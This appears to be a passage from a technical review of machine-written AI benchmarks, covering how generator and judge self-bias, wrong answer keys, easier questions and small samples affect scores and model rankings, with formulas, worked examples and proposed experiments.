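self-bias = (relative score on the model's own test) − (relative score on a human-written test)

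Suppose a model scores 0.80 on its own test, where the reference models average 0.64, and 0.70 on a human-written test, where they average 0.61. Its relative scores are 1.25 and 1.15, so its self-bias is about 0.10. If its relative score had stayed at 1.15, it would have scored about 0.73 on its own test, so the advantage is six to seven percentage points.

The researchers, who also built BenchMaker, had seven models from 2024 and 2025 use it to write tests modeled on MATH and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark they use to measure language understanding. Each model then took all the tests. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

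The formula misjudges self-bias when a model saw the human-written test in training. That model's relative score on the test is too high, so its self-bias looks too small. Yuan and colleagues found significant signs of such training in two of the seven models for mathematics and in four for language understanding. The other models look more self-biased than they are, because the contaminated ones raise the reference average. These errors distort the figures for single models but cancel out in the averages, because the seven models were also the reference models in this experiment and their relative scores on any one test must therefore average exactly 1.

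### Why a wrong answer key helps its author

Yuan and colleagues looked for three causes of self-bias, changing one feature of the test at a time. They measured the effect of style by having a model reword human-written questions. They measured the effect of wrong answer keys by having the model answer human-written questions and using its answers as the key. They measured the effect of its choice of subjects by having it write the questions, which OpenAI's o3-mini then reworded and answered. Ideally, human annotators would have done this last step, but it was too much work across so many settings.

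| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Choice of subjects | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Style | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Sum of the three | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The percentages are shares of the sum, which is larger than the self-bias, so the causes must overlap. Wrong keys are still clearly the largest cause. The figure for subjects is the least certain, because o3-mini may make some of the same mistakes as the models it was checking.

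An error in the answer key helps the model that wrote it, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose models A and B each answer a question correctly 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. When A is wrong, it always answers 12, and when B is wrong, it always answers 15. If A writes the key, A later matches it 52% of the time, because both answers are correct with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and both are 12 with probability 0.4 × 0.4. B matches A's key only when both are correct, which is 36% of the time. A therefore scores 16 points higher than B, although the two models are equally accurate.

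Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over any group of models, expected scores are never lower with self-written answer keys than with keys from the whole group. The proof doesn't cover each model separately, and a model that makes varied mistakes can score lower with its own key. Model A, for example, matches its own key 52% of the time but would match a perfect key 60% of the time. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time always gets credit for it when it writes the key.

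Better models also lose a point each time they correctly answer a question that the generator got wrong. *Ask-E* (2026) concludes that a test whose key consists of the generator's answers can only measure models weaker than the generator.

### When the author also grades the answers

Open-ended answers need a judge, which can add a bias of its own. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), from Google and ETH Zurich, separated the two effects using translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote 200 texts in each of several languages, translated one another's texts and graded the translations. The researchers turned the grades into rankings from 1 (best) to 3 and calculated

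bias = (rank a model gives itself) − (average rank the other two models give it)

A negative number means that the model ranks itself better than the others rank it. To isolate the effect of writing the test, the researchers had a separate translation metric grade the results. To isolate the effect of judging, they used texts written by people. These are the averages for translation into English from four languages with little training data (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo):

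| Model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges a human-written test | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When a model did both the writing and the judging, it ranked itself first in every case. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, and all three models were significantly more biased when doing both than when writing alone. But only Claude was more biased when doing both than when judging alone. That comparison is loose because the texts were different, but it suggests that judging was the larger problem for Gemini and GPT-4.1.

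The formula treats the other two models' judgments as correct. A model that really is the best would therefore appear biased if the other two did not rate it as the best. This problem matters less for the writing-only result, because the metric that graded it is unrelated to the three models.

A model's advantage on a test it wrote seems to come from repetitive text. In languages they know poorly, models reuse a small stock of phrases, and each model has its own. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same words excessively, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts repeats a single word dozens of times, yet Gemini translated it into a normal English paragraph. Gemini was better than the other models at removing the repetition when it translated its own texts, but it usually failed too. Its translations kept the repetition in 81% of its faulty Bemba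 texts, while Claude's translations of those texts kept it in 95%.

Bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, at no more than 0.15 in either direction. The researchers also tested open-ended chat, with each model writing the prompts and grading the replies. They describe the bias in chat as near zero in English and Korean, and larger in Bemba and Aymara. That fits Gemini, whose bias was −0.02 in English and −0.39 in Bemba, but GPT-4.1 had almost the same bias in both languages (−0.21 and −0.22), so writing in English doesn't guarantee a fair test.

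Self-bias also matters less when the models under test differ greatly in quality. The same three models put three weaker open-weight models in the same order, although GPT-4.1 ranked Qwen3-32B somewhat lower than the other two did.

### Evidence from coding and agent tasks

Two benchmarks closer to office work found little self-bias on average. For *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 write code-completion tasks from the same prompts, then tested nine newer models on them. They predicted whether a model would pass a task based on which model it was, the family of the model that wrote the task, the programming language, the type of task and the length of the answer. They also included a term for whether the two models came from the same company, and that term was small and not statistically significant.

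This is consistent with the results on mathematics. Kumarappan and colleagues run the code to check every answer, which removes many of the wrong answer keys that caused most of the bias in mathematics. Their generators were also older than the tested models, so no model took a test it had written.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, had several model families write tasks for agents that use online tools. A program, not a language model, decides whether an agent has succeeded. Models did only 0.5 points better on tasks from their own family than on the rest, on average, but this average hides large differences:

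| Model | Own family's tasks solved | Other tasks solved | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 |

These differences are hard to interpret because the scores come from different tasks. If Claude happened to write hard tasks and GPT easy ones, the table would look much the same even without self-bias. Some groups are also small. Going by the published percentages, GPT models wrote only about 45 of the 750 tasks, and Claude models about 30. Dividing each score by the other models' average on the same tasks, as in the SILENCER formula, would correct for difficulty.

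Kamiński and colleagues also recalculated the ranking after excluding, for each model, the tasks written by its own family. GLM-5.1 fell from second to third place, and the rest of the ranking hardly changed. This is an easy check for any benchmark whose tasks were written by several models, but it can favour a family that writes unusually hard tasks, because its models are no longer scored on them.

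Two smaller checks also fail to separate self-bias from question difficulty or model ability. On the psychiatric benchmark *MentalBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 35.5% on questions it had generated and 36.7% and 36.0% on questions from two other models. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compares each model family's average score on its own test with the average of all other models on that test, and finds differences near zero. But a weak family with a strong self-bias could also produce a difference of zero, because the two effects would cancel out.

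### Four remedies and their effect

Yuan and colleagues reduce self-bias by having several generators correct one another:

1. **Pooled attributes:** each generator proposes attributes for the questions, such as the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Each then merges everyone's proposals into one list and uses it to write questions, so its own favorite subjects have less influence.
2. **Cross-paraphrasing:** a randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning.
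3. **Label calibration:** all the generators answer the question. The original author reads their answers and reasoning, then decides on the key.
4. **Weighted ensemble:** the finished benchmark mixes questions from all the generators. A program starts with equal shares and averages the models' scores across the tests. It then gives a larger share to each test whose scores correlate well with that average, and repeats the calculation until the shares settle.

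In mathematics, the steps had these effects:

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with scores on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Pooled attributes only | 0.118 | 0.789 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.795 |
| Label calibration only | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| All three, with equal shares from each generator | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| All three, with weighted shares | 0.014 | 0.939 |

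Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full method cut the average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 and raised the correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens.

Most of the reduction in bias comes from mixing the generators. In mathematics, the three steps that change the questions and keys lowered the bias by 0.02, and equal mixing lowered it by another 0.08. In a mix of seven, each model has written a seventh of the questions, so its advantage on them has little effect on its total score. With equal shares, the bias was 0.031 for three generators and 0.008 for seven. A builder with limited time should therefore add generators first and weights later. A model outside the pool still has no questions of its own, so it probably remains at a slight disadvantage.

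Mixing reduces the bias but does not correct the answer keys. Even after label calibration, o3-mini judged only 89.2% of the keys to be correct, up from 87.7%. The share for Gemini 2.0 Flash's keys fell slightly, from 90.0% to 89.1%, perhaps because weaker models led it to change some correct answers.

Errors that all the models share also survive every step. If all seven generators give the same wrong answer, calibration confirms it, and the weighting doesn't help because it gives more weight to tests that agree with the others. The self-bias formula can't detect such an error either, because every model benefits equally. On SynthCorp's loyalty-member question, for example, a strong model repeated the mistake in the draft key. A person or a better model that answered correctly would lose the point. Kumarappan and colleagues point out that modern models learn from much of the same data, which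 is a reason to expect shared patterns.

Another approach is to leave the generator fewer decisions. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about people's movements in video, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the generator and one of the tested models. Gemini only fills in fixed question templates, and existing video annotations supply the right and wrong answers. Gemini is also one of four models that try to answer without seeing the video, and questions that it and at least one other model get right are removed. This filter could overcorrect (this is an inference), because it removes some of Gemini's lucky guesses while a tested model outside those four keeps its own.

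### One model in three roles

DRBench's paper gives conflicting accounts of whether Llama 3.1 models or GPT-4o wrote most of the benchmark. According to the appendix on costs, GPT-4o did, but another appendix, on experimental settings, supports Llama-3.1-405B. Both models were also tested on the benchmark, and GPT-4o was the judge. If the appendix on costs is right, GPT-4o graded its own answers to a test it had mostly written.

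The main cause of self-bias in mathematics should matter less in DRBench, because the generator invents the private facts and so can't get them wrong. But the answer key also depends on which facts the generator treats as important. An agent running on the same model may choose the same facts for its report, just as a model repeats its own wrong answers. The agent's search queries may also match the wording of files that the same model wrote. Both effects are guesses, and nobody has measured them in DRBench.

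The published scores rule out a very large advantage for either model that may have written the test, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 results without a planning step, GPT-5 had the highest recall of the nine models, at 36.5%. GPT-4o came sixth with 16.2%, and Llama-3.1-405B came seventh with 16.1%.

A smaller advantage could still have affected the lower rankings. The nine models averaged 20.4%, so a self-bias of 0.10 would add about two points of recall. Without those two points, GPT-4o would have scored about 14% and fallen behind Llama-3.1-405B and Llama-3.1-70B. Bias is much less likely to explain GPT-5's lead. GPT-5 scored 13.7 points more than the next model, Qwen-2.5-72B, and an advantage that large would require a bias of 0.67. If GPT-4o's tasks favoured the whole family, other OpenAI models would also have done unusually well, and they did not.

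The judge swap on 15 tasks gives separate evidence about GPT-4o as a judge:

| Agent's model | GPT-4o as judge | Llama-3.1-405B as judge | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.63% | 38.92% | −0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.26% | 29.54% | −0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 26.82% | 26.11% | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 20.16% | 19.72% | −0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 17.31% | 16.85% | −0.46 |

GPT-4o's score fell less than most when it stopped judging. If it had favored its own reports, its score should have fallen more than the others. This is fairly good evidence that neither judge scored its own reports much more favorably than the other judge did, at least for recall.

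But this swap replaces one possible generator with another, so no outside model judged the reports, and a preference that both judges share would not show up. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, a 2026 study of feedback quality, cites evidence that changing the judge doesn't remove bias, because judges favour text that resembles their own, whoever wrote it.

*Play Favorites* (2025) adds that a judge's bias is hard to identify without an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings. DRBench already has human verdicts on 264 facts. If those facts come from several agents, counting the judge's mistakes separately for each model could show whether GPT-4o credits its own statements too readily.

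### The experiment that would settle it

None of these checks shows whether the tasks themselves favor their author. To find out, the builders would give GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B the same company profiles, personas, web pages and prompts, and have each draft a full set of tasks. Reviewers would edit both sets without knowing which model wrote them. Agents running on each model would then take both sets, with people or an unrelated model as the judge. The results might look like this invented example:

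| Agent's model | Recall on GPT-4o's tasks | Recall on Llama's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16% | 17% |

GPT-4o scores 4 points higher on its own tasks than on Llama's, and Llama scores 1 point higher on its own than on GPT-4o's, so the average advantage is 2.5 points. A difference in difficulty that is the same for both agents doesn't affect this average. If GPT-4o's tasks were 1 point easier for both, GPT-4o's advantage would appear 1 point larger and Llama's 1 point smaller.

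The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. Across the five tasks with separate published results, the gap in recall between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, averaged over three runs, had a standard deviation of about 7 points. If other tasks vary as much, 30 tasks from each generator would measure the average advantage to within about 1.7 points, only just enough to detect an advantage of two points, and 100 from each would measure it to within about 0.9. The real margins could be wider, because five tasks are few for estimating that variation and tasks from the same company aren't fully independent.

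A third set of tasks, written by a model that isn't being tested, would show whether GPT-4o's and Llama's tasks both favour the same group of models. It would also give the builders a replacement if either original set proved unfair.

Before generating anything new, DRBench's builders could check their logs to see which model wrote each fact and file. If both models contributed, they could compare the agents' existing scores on the two groups of facts in the same way. This would need no new runs, but the result would be less certain than that of a planned experiment because the models may have worked on different kinds of tasks.

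## Whether machine-written tests are as hard and rank models the same way

A machine-written test can be fair to the model that wrote it and still be too easy, or rank models differently than a human-written test would. To study both problems, Gill and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite two reading tests and gave the human and machine versions to the same five models.

### Rewriting two reading tests

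The first test, CondaQA, is about negation. In one example, a man loses all his possessions in a fire except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterward. Each question comes with four versions of the passage: the original, a paraphrase, one that changes what the negation covers (the guitar burns too) and one that removes the negation. A model solves the "full bundle" only if it answers correctly for all four, so guessing or relying on single words is less likely to work.

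The second test, DROP, requires arithmetic, counting or comparison using information in a passage. Some questions have an edited version with an extra reasoning step. The score, token F1, measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the stored answer. A numeric answer gets either full credit or none.

The researchers first gave GPT-4-Turbo the crowdworkers' instructions, but few of the resulting questions were valid. With new prompts, only 37.5% of the CondaQA questions and 25% of the DROP questions followed the guidelines. The researchers then had the model write eight questions for each passage and kept the first one that passed a series of model-run checks. After they revised the prompts and checks several times, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. All 16 questions from the final DROP prompt had been valid in a pilot, which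 was too small to reveal the remaining errors.

Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students then compared human and machine items and chose the ones that followed the guidelines better. They preferred the machine's CondaQA paraphrases in 32% of cases and the human ones in 19%, with ties in the rest. The gap was smaller for CondaQA questions, at 35.5% to 32.3%. They clearly preferred the human items only for DROP's edited questions, by 34% to 19%. Gill and colleagues think the machine items did well because they were simpler and followed the definitions strictly, while human writers interpreted the rules more freely.

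For the test of difficulty, they kept only machine items that one of them had judged valid and on which at least two of three crowdworkers gave the same answer. Wrong answer keys therefore probably had little effect on these results:

| Model | CondaQA full bundles, human | CondaQA full bundles, machine | DROP, human | DROP, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% | 74.3 | 90.9 |
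| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5% | 45.5% | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5% | 38.6% | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2% | 36.4% | 50.5 | 74.6 |

Every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the machine-written version of DROP. On CondaQA, three models solved more of the machine-written bundles and two solved fewer. All five scored higher on the machine-written questions about unedited passages, by an average of 7 points.

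The DROP gap is probably much smaller than it looks, because the human-written questions in this comparison seem to be unusually hard. They include only questions for which other researchers had written an edited version. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 questions from the ordinary human-written test. Its score on the machine-written version is 23 points higher than the first of these scores but less than 2 points higher than the second. The CondaQA comparison doesn't have this problem. For example, o3-mini got 72.4% of the questions about unedited passages right both in the sample and in the full human-written set.

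Some of the remaining gap may exist because only the machine questions went through the new agreement check, which may have removed hard questions along with ambiguous ones. Gill and colleagues also suspect that breaking the writing task into small, checked steps made the machine questions easier. The human CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the machine ones 18.

### Calculating ranking agreement

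An easy test can still be useful if it puts models in the right order. A common measure of agreement between two orders is Kendall's tau, which compares the models two at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Tau is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. Gill and colleagues don't report tau, but their results are enough to calculate it.

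Five models make ten pairs. On DROP, both versions put all ten pairs in the same order, so tau is 1. On CondaQA's full bundles, three pairs are in the same order and six are reversed. The remaining pair, GPT-4-Turbo and Qwen, ties on the human version and counts as neither, so tau is (3 − 6) / 10, or −0.3. Four of the six reversals occur because Llama falls from first place to last. Without Llama, tau is about 0.17.

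Gill and colleagues conclude from CondaQA that synthetic tests can't reliably replace human ones, even for comparing models. Five models are too few to support that. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, so two unrelated tests would rank them identically less than 1% of the time. The perfect match on DROP is therefore good evidence of agreement. But unrelated tests would give a tau of −0.2 or lower about 41% of the time, so the −0.3 on CondaQA isn't evidence that the machine version reverses the true order. It also can't rule out moderate agreement among models in general.

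The scores are also uncertain. Judging from the percentages, there were 43 human bundles, of which Llama solved 22 and the other four models between 16 and 18, so one or two bundles decide the order of those four. Llama's lead depends partly on how the researchers ran the test. On the full human-written set, it beat o3-mini by 48.5% to 45.9% when all four passages appeared in one chat, but lost by 36.2% to 40.3% when each passage had its own chat. The order isn't stable even on the human-written version, so the machine's writing may not be why the ranking changed.

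### Tests written from documents

Studies with more models have found better agreement. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) describes a program that generates tests from collections of documents. The program splits each document into sections, then has a language model list the topics in each section and write one question per topic, with an answer and an explanation. To compare these tests with human-written ones, Majurski and Matuszek took 100 passages from each of 12 existing question-answering datasets, generated new questions from them, and had 13 models answer both the new questions and the original ones.

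The Pearson correlation measures how closely models' scores on one test follow their scores on the other, and the Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. With multiple-choice questions from a mix of five generators, the Pearson correlation was 0.743 and the Spearman correlation was 0.907. The best single generator, Llama 4 Maverick, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.923.

GPT-4.1 mini was the clearest failure. Its questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100%, and the Pearson correlation fell to 0.276. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the questions included so much detail that they helped the models answer. In the CondaQA study, by contrast, the machine-written questions were shorter than the human ones and still easier, so length alone doesn't determine how hard a question is.

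Llama 4 Maverick had rewritten most of the human-written questions in this comparison to make sense without the passage, and had added wrong answers to choose from. It was also the generator with the best agreement, so its rewriting could have made its own questions look better. But the results barely changed when other models did the rewriting.

Agreement was weaker for open-ended questions, the kind that research benchmarks use. The mix of five generators had a rank correlation of 0.610, and single generators ranged from 0.42 to 0.85. The drop from 0.907 to 0.610 matters to anyone choosing between similar models, although Majurski and Matuszek write that the question format changes none of their findings.

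They also recreated six subjects of MMLU-Pro from free textbooks, using a single generator. The rank correlation was 0.83, although they hadn't matched the textbooks' topics to the exam's. This is a stronger test than the first, because the generator didn't work from the same passages as the human writers. They checked 120 of the questions by hand and found nine that were badly formed or had a wrong answer.

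Averaging over subjects can make agreement look better than it is for any one subject. *YourBench* (2025) recreated seven subjects of MMLU, an older general-knowledge exam, from Wikipedia pages and tested eight models. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation between the original and recreated scores was 0.30. After averaging, it was 1. The paper describes this as the ranking of models but counts seven data points, which matches the number of subjects, not models, so the second figure may not measure agreement on how models rank.

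### Rankings of search settings and of language models

The same machine-written questions can be good for one comparison and bad for another. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* tested this with question-answering systems that search a document collection before answering. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each of four collections, two of them internal to the software company Pega. The researchers compared these with 94 to 100 human questions per collection.

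In the first experiment, all the systems used the same language model but different search settings. They retrieved one, five or ten passages, and one of the ten-passage systems also accepted weak matches. The systems ranked in mostly the same order on human and machine questions. Tau averaged 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and 0.67 when they used two other measures of similarity to the stored answer.

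Context precision, which measures how highly the search ranks the useful passages, did badly, with an average tau of only 0.08. A single passage was usually enough for the machine questions, so every setting scored well on them, but the one-passage system did clearly worse on most of the human question sets. A builder who relied on the machine questions might conclude that retrieving one passage is enough, when real users' questions need several.

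In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the search settings and compared five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The rankings from human-written and machine-written tests now differed substantially, and tau was close to zero or negative for several combinations of collection and measure.

The researchers suggest that writing style contributed to the difference. All the systems in the first experiment used the same model, so their answers had a similar style. The styles differed in the second, so how closely an answer matched the stored one could depend on how each model writes. GPT-4o had also written the questions and stored answers, so self-bias may have contributed. But the rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use the stored answers, so the questions themselves must matter. The machine-written questions were simpler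 and more specific than most of the human-written ones.

Other studies of search systems also find fairly good agreement between rankings from synthetic and real queries. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025), which reports on a shared test for search researchers, found that systems ranked similarly on both. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that systems tended to score higher on synthetic queries, but tau between the rankings was still moderate to high. These results support using synthetic queries to choose a search system, but are weaker evidence for using them to choose the language model that writes the answers.

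### Why some rankings agree more than others

Much of the difference between these studies may come from how far apart the compared systems are. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, and each puts a particular pair of models in the right order with probability *p*. The tests agree on the pair when both are right or both are wrong, so the pair's expected contribution to tau is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

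If one model is much stronger, *p* might be 0.99 and the contribution 0.96. If the models are close and *p* is 0.7, the contribution is only 0.16. Two equally good human-written tests would therefore often rank similar models differently. Majurski and Matuszek's models ranged from 3 or 4 billion parameters to large commercial models such as GPT-4.1, so many of the pairs were probably easy to order. The high correlation they found doesn't show that the method can separate two leading models.

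The studies also suggest some features of the test that help:

- **Room at the top:** if nearly every model gets nearly every question right, a few errors decide the order.
- **The same kind of task:** in the search-settings experiment, agreement was highest on the two collections where the human and machine questions and answers had more similar lengths.
- **Scoring that ignores style:** multiple-choice answers leave little room for a model's writing to affect the score.
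- **Enough questions:** small samples produce different orders even when the questions are equally good.

DRBench has some of these features. Even the best models score well below the maximum, and its judge checks for specific facts, so style has less effect on the scores. But its tasks are open-ended, and its planted facts may be easier to find and recognize than the evidence in real files. None of the studies above tests whether that difference changes how models rank.

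### How small a difference a test can detect

A benchmark's resolution is the smallest difference between models that it can distinguish from chance. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* shows how large that difference can be, even with computed answer keys and no LLM judge. Nine models answered the same 33 questions about one invented financial-technology company, three times each:

| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval | Runs without an answer, of 99 | Accuracy in the other runs |
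|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.8% | 61.6–90.9% | 13 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.7% | 54.5–83.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 52.5–81.8% | 21 | 85.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.7% | 51.5–82.8% | 21 | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 50.5–81.8% | 16 | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.6% | 47.5–78.8% | 7 | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.6% | 40.4–72.7% | 5 | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 55.6% | 39.4–71.7% | 27 | 76.4% |
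| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.4% | 27.3–58.6% | 2 | 43.3% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts.

Nine models make 36 pairs. If all the models were equally good and the builders accepted any difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, they would expect about two false findings. They therefore applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each pair. Only three differences passed: Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.6 each beat GPT-5.4 mini. Opus 4.8 scored 9 points higher than Opus 5, but that isn't enough to establish that it is better.

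Sonnet 4.6's lead of 21 points over GPT-5.4 mini passed, while Opus 5's lead of 25 points over the same model did not. This can happen because all the models answer the same questions, so the evidence depends on how consistently one model beats the other on the questions that only one of them solves. If model A solves seven questions that B fails, and B solves none that A fails, A leads by 21 points. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven only 1.6% of the time. If A instead solves 12 questions that B fails, and B solves four that A fails, A's lead grows to 24 points, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 7.7% of the time.

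A builder can roughly estimate how many questions a test needs by assuming that two models get different results on a quarter of them. With 33 questions, one model has to lead by about 17 points for the lead to be statistically significant at the 5% level in a single comparison, or by about 28 points after a strict correction for 36 comparisons. For a 5-point lead to be significant, the test needs about 400 questions for a single comparison and about 1,000 with the correction. Even then, a true 5-point advantage would produce a significant result only about half the time, because the measured lead varies.

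Rerunning the same questions reduces the noise from individual runs but doesn't add new questions. Difficulty also matters, because questions that nearly every model passes or fails do little to separate the models. The nine models averaged 92.6% on simple filtering and 3.7% on questions that need several linked steps, so fewer than 33 questions determined most of the ranking.

The ranking also depends on the limits the builders set. Each run allowed 25 turns, and most of the runs without an answer were cut off before the model gave one. Leaving those runs out would drop GPT-5.6 Sol from second place to sixth, but it would also be too generous to the other models, because models probably run out of turns on the hardest questions. Still, the published ranking partly measures how few turns models need, and a company willing to pay for longer runs might see a different order.

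*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports a seemingly more optimistic result. It takes random samples of tasks from several agent benchmarks and averages each model's scores. Samples of 15 tasks per benchmark gave an average rank correlation of 0.932 with the ranking from the complete set, and samples of 30 gave 0.976. But each sample covers several benchmarks, so it contains many more than 15 tasks. The samples are also part of the complete set, so both share any fault in the tasks. The paper does not claim that the complete ranking is valid.

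### Results with newer generators

GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and a stronger one might write harder questions, but most recent results that measure difficulty directly still find that machine-written tests are easier. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) used 25 language models, including current ones from 11 laboratories, to write 62,899 documents on assigned subjects. The test is to sort documents into 21 library classes. A simple word-based classifier, trained and tested on each collection separately, scored 0.88 on the machine-written documents, 0.51 on passages from Project Gutenberg (a library of free books), and 0.56 on real catalog records.

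One possible reason is that the machine-written documents name their subject about three times as often as the Gutenberg passages. When Bommarito deleted the words that name the subject, the average score of 21 text-comparison models fell by 3.4 points on the machine-written documents and 1.2 on the Gutenberg passages. The gap between the two collections was about 37 points, so these words explain only a small part of it.

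The rankings carried over much better than the scores. For 24 models, the rank correlations between the machine-written documents and the two human collections were 0.870 and 0.765. The two human collections had a correlation of 0.958 with each other, but the uncertainty is too large to show that the machine-written documents did worse. When Bommarito removed the three weakest models, the lowest correlation fell to 0.655, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. As the calculation with *p* predicts, agreement was weaker among models of similar ability.

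SHELF tests how well models represent documents, while *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) tests agents. Experts prepared 37 data-analysis tasks. An automated pipeline produced another 47 from published physics papers, and an expert reviewed those tasks. Nine configurations of two coding agents averaged 1.88 out of 4 on the expert tasks and 3.07 on the automated ones. The researchers think the automated tasks were narrower and needed fewer expert judgments, so they don't treat those tasks as an extension of the original benchmark.

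Weak models may benefit most from easy questions. *STELLAR-E* (2026) found that, compared with a human-written dataset, its synthetic questions raised weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. This brings scores closer together and makes the models harder to rank. The gap between the best and worst models also narrowed on DROP, from 24 points on the human-written questions to 16 on the machine-written ones.

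*SciCoQA* (2026) tests whether models can find mismatches between a scientific paper and its code. Some of the mismatches are real, and a generator planted the others. Models' recall on the two kinds had a Pearson correlation of 0.94. The researchers recommend using the planted mismatches to compare models and the real ones to measure how well a model performs. The correlation is probably high partly because the generator only has to change existing material, not invent a whole task.

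Some recent studies rate machine-written problems at least as highly as human-written ones, but these ratings are opinions about the problems. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two language models rated problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro higher on average than problems from Humanity's Last Exam. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred generated science benchmarks to human ones, though both had written some of the generated ones. Such ratings can't show whether the problems are as hard for models as human-written ones. In the CondaQA study, experts often preferred the machine-written items, even though those items were easier for models to answer.

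*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) measured how many of an airline's rules simulated customers' requests break, which could make a task harder. Requests in tasks written largely by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 1.5 to 2.3 rules on average, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 in a well-known handmade benchmark. Language models counted the violations, and their counts agreed fairly well with a human's on 50 tasks. But the researchers didn't run any agents on the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the extra violations made them harder. A request that breaks two rules may be easier to refuse than one that breaks a single obscure rule.

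### Making the questions harder

Simply asking a generator for hard questions doesn't work well, because models are poor judges of difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' difficulty labels with the measured difficulty of items from a large reading and writing test. All the models had trouble recognizing the hard items, and GPT-5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were. A stronger generator could therefore be worse at recognizing hard questions, because more questions are easy for it.

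Copying the difficulty of an existing task is also hard. *AutoDataBench* (2026) gave agents a task and a target model's record on it, then asked them for a new task with a similar structure that tested the model in the same ways. No agent scored above 20 out of 100.

Testing the questions while writing them works better. Yuan and colleagues, who built BenchMaker, first simply prompted GPT-4o mini for mathematics questions. Models got 63.5% of the hardest fifth wrong, compared with 75.2% for the human-written MATH benchmark. Adding steps to correct the answer keys lowered the error rate on the hardest questions from 62.8% to 51.5%, presumably because models were no longer marked wrong for right answers.

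BenchMaker's techniques for increasing difficulty, such as adding reasoning steps, then raised the error rate to the level of MATH. They also raised the correlation with models' scores on MATH from 0.838 to 0.935. On language understanding, the full method reached a correlation of 0.967 across 12 models. Machine-written tests therefore need not be easier, even with a modest generator, although part of the higher error rate may again come from faulty answer keys.

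### Comparing a new benchmark with human-written tasks

To test whether a benchmark like DRBench ranks models the same way a human-written one would, a builder can have experts write 60 tasks for the same companies, with the same format and scoring. The builder randomly splits these into two sets of 30, draws 30 machine-written tasks, and runs at least ten models on all three sets. The models should include several of similar ability, because users have trouble choosing between such models.

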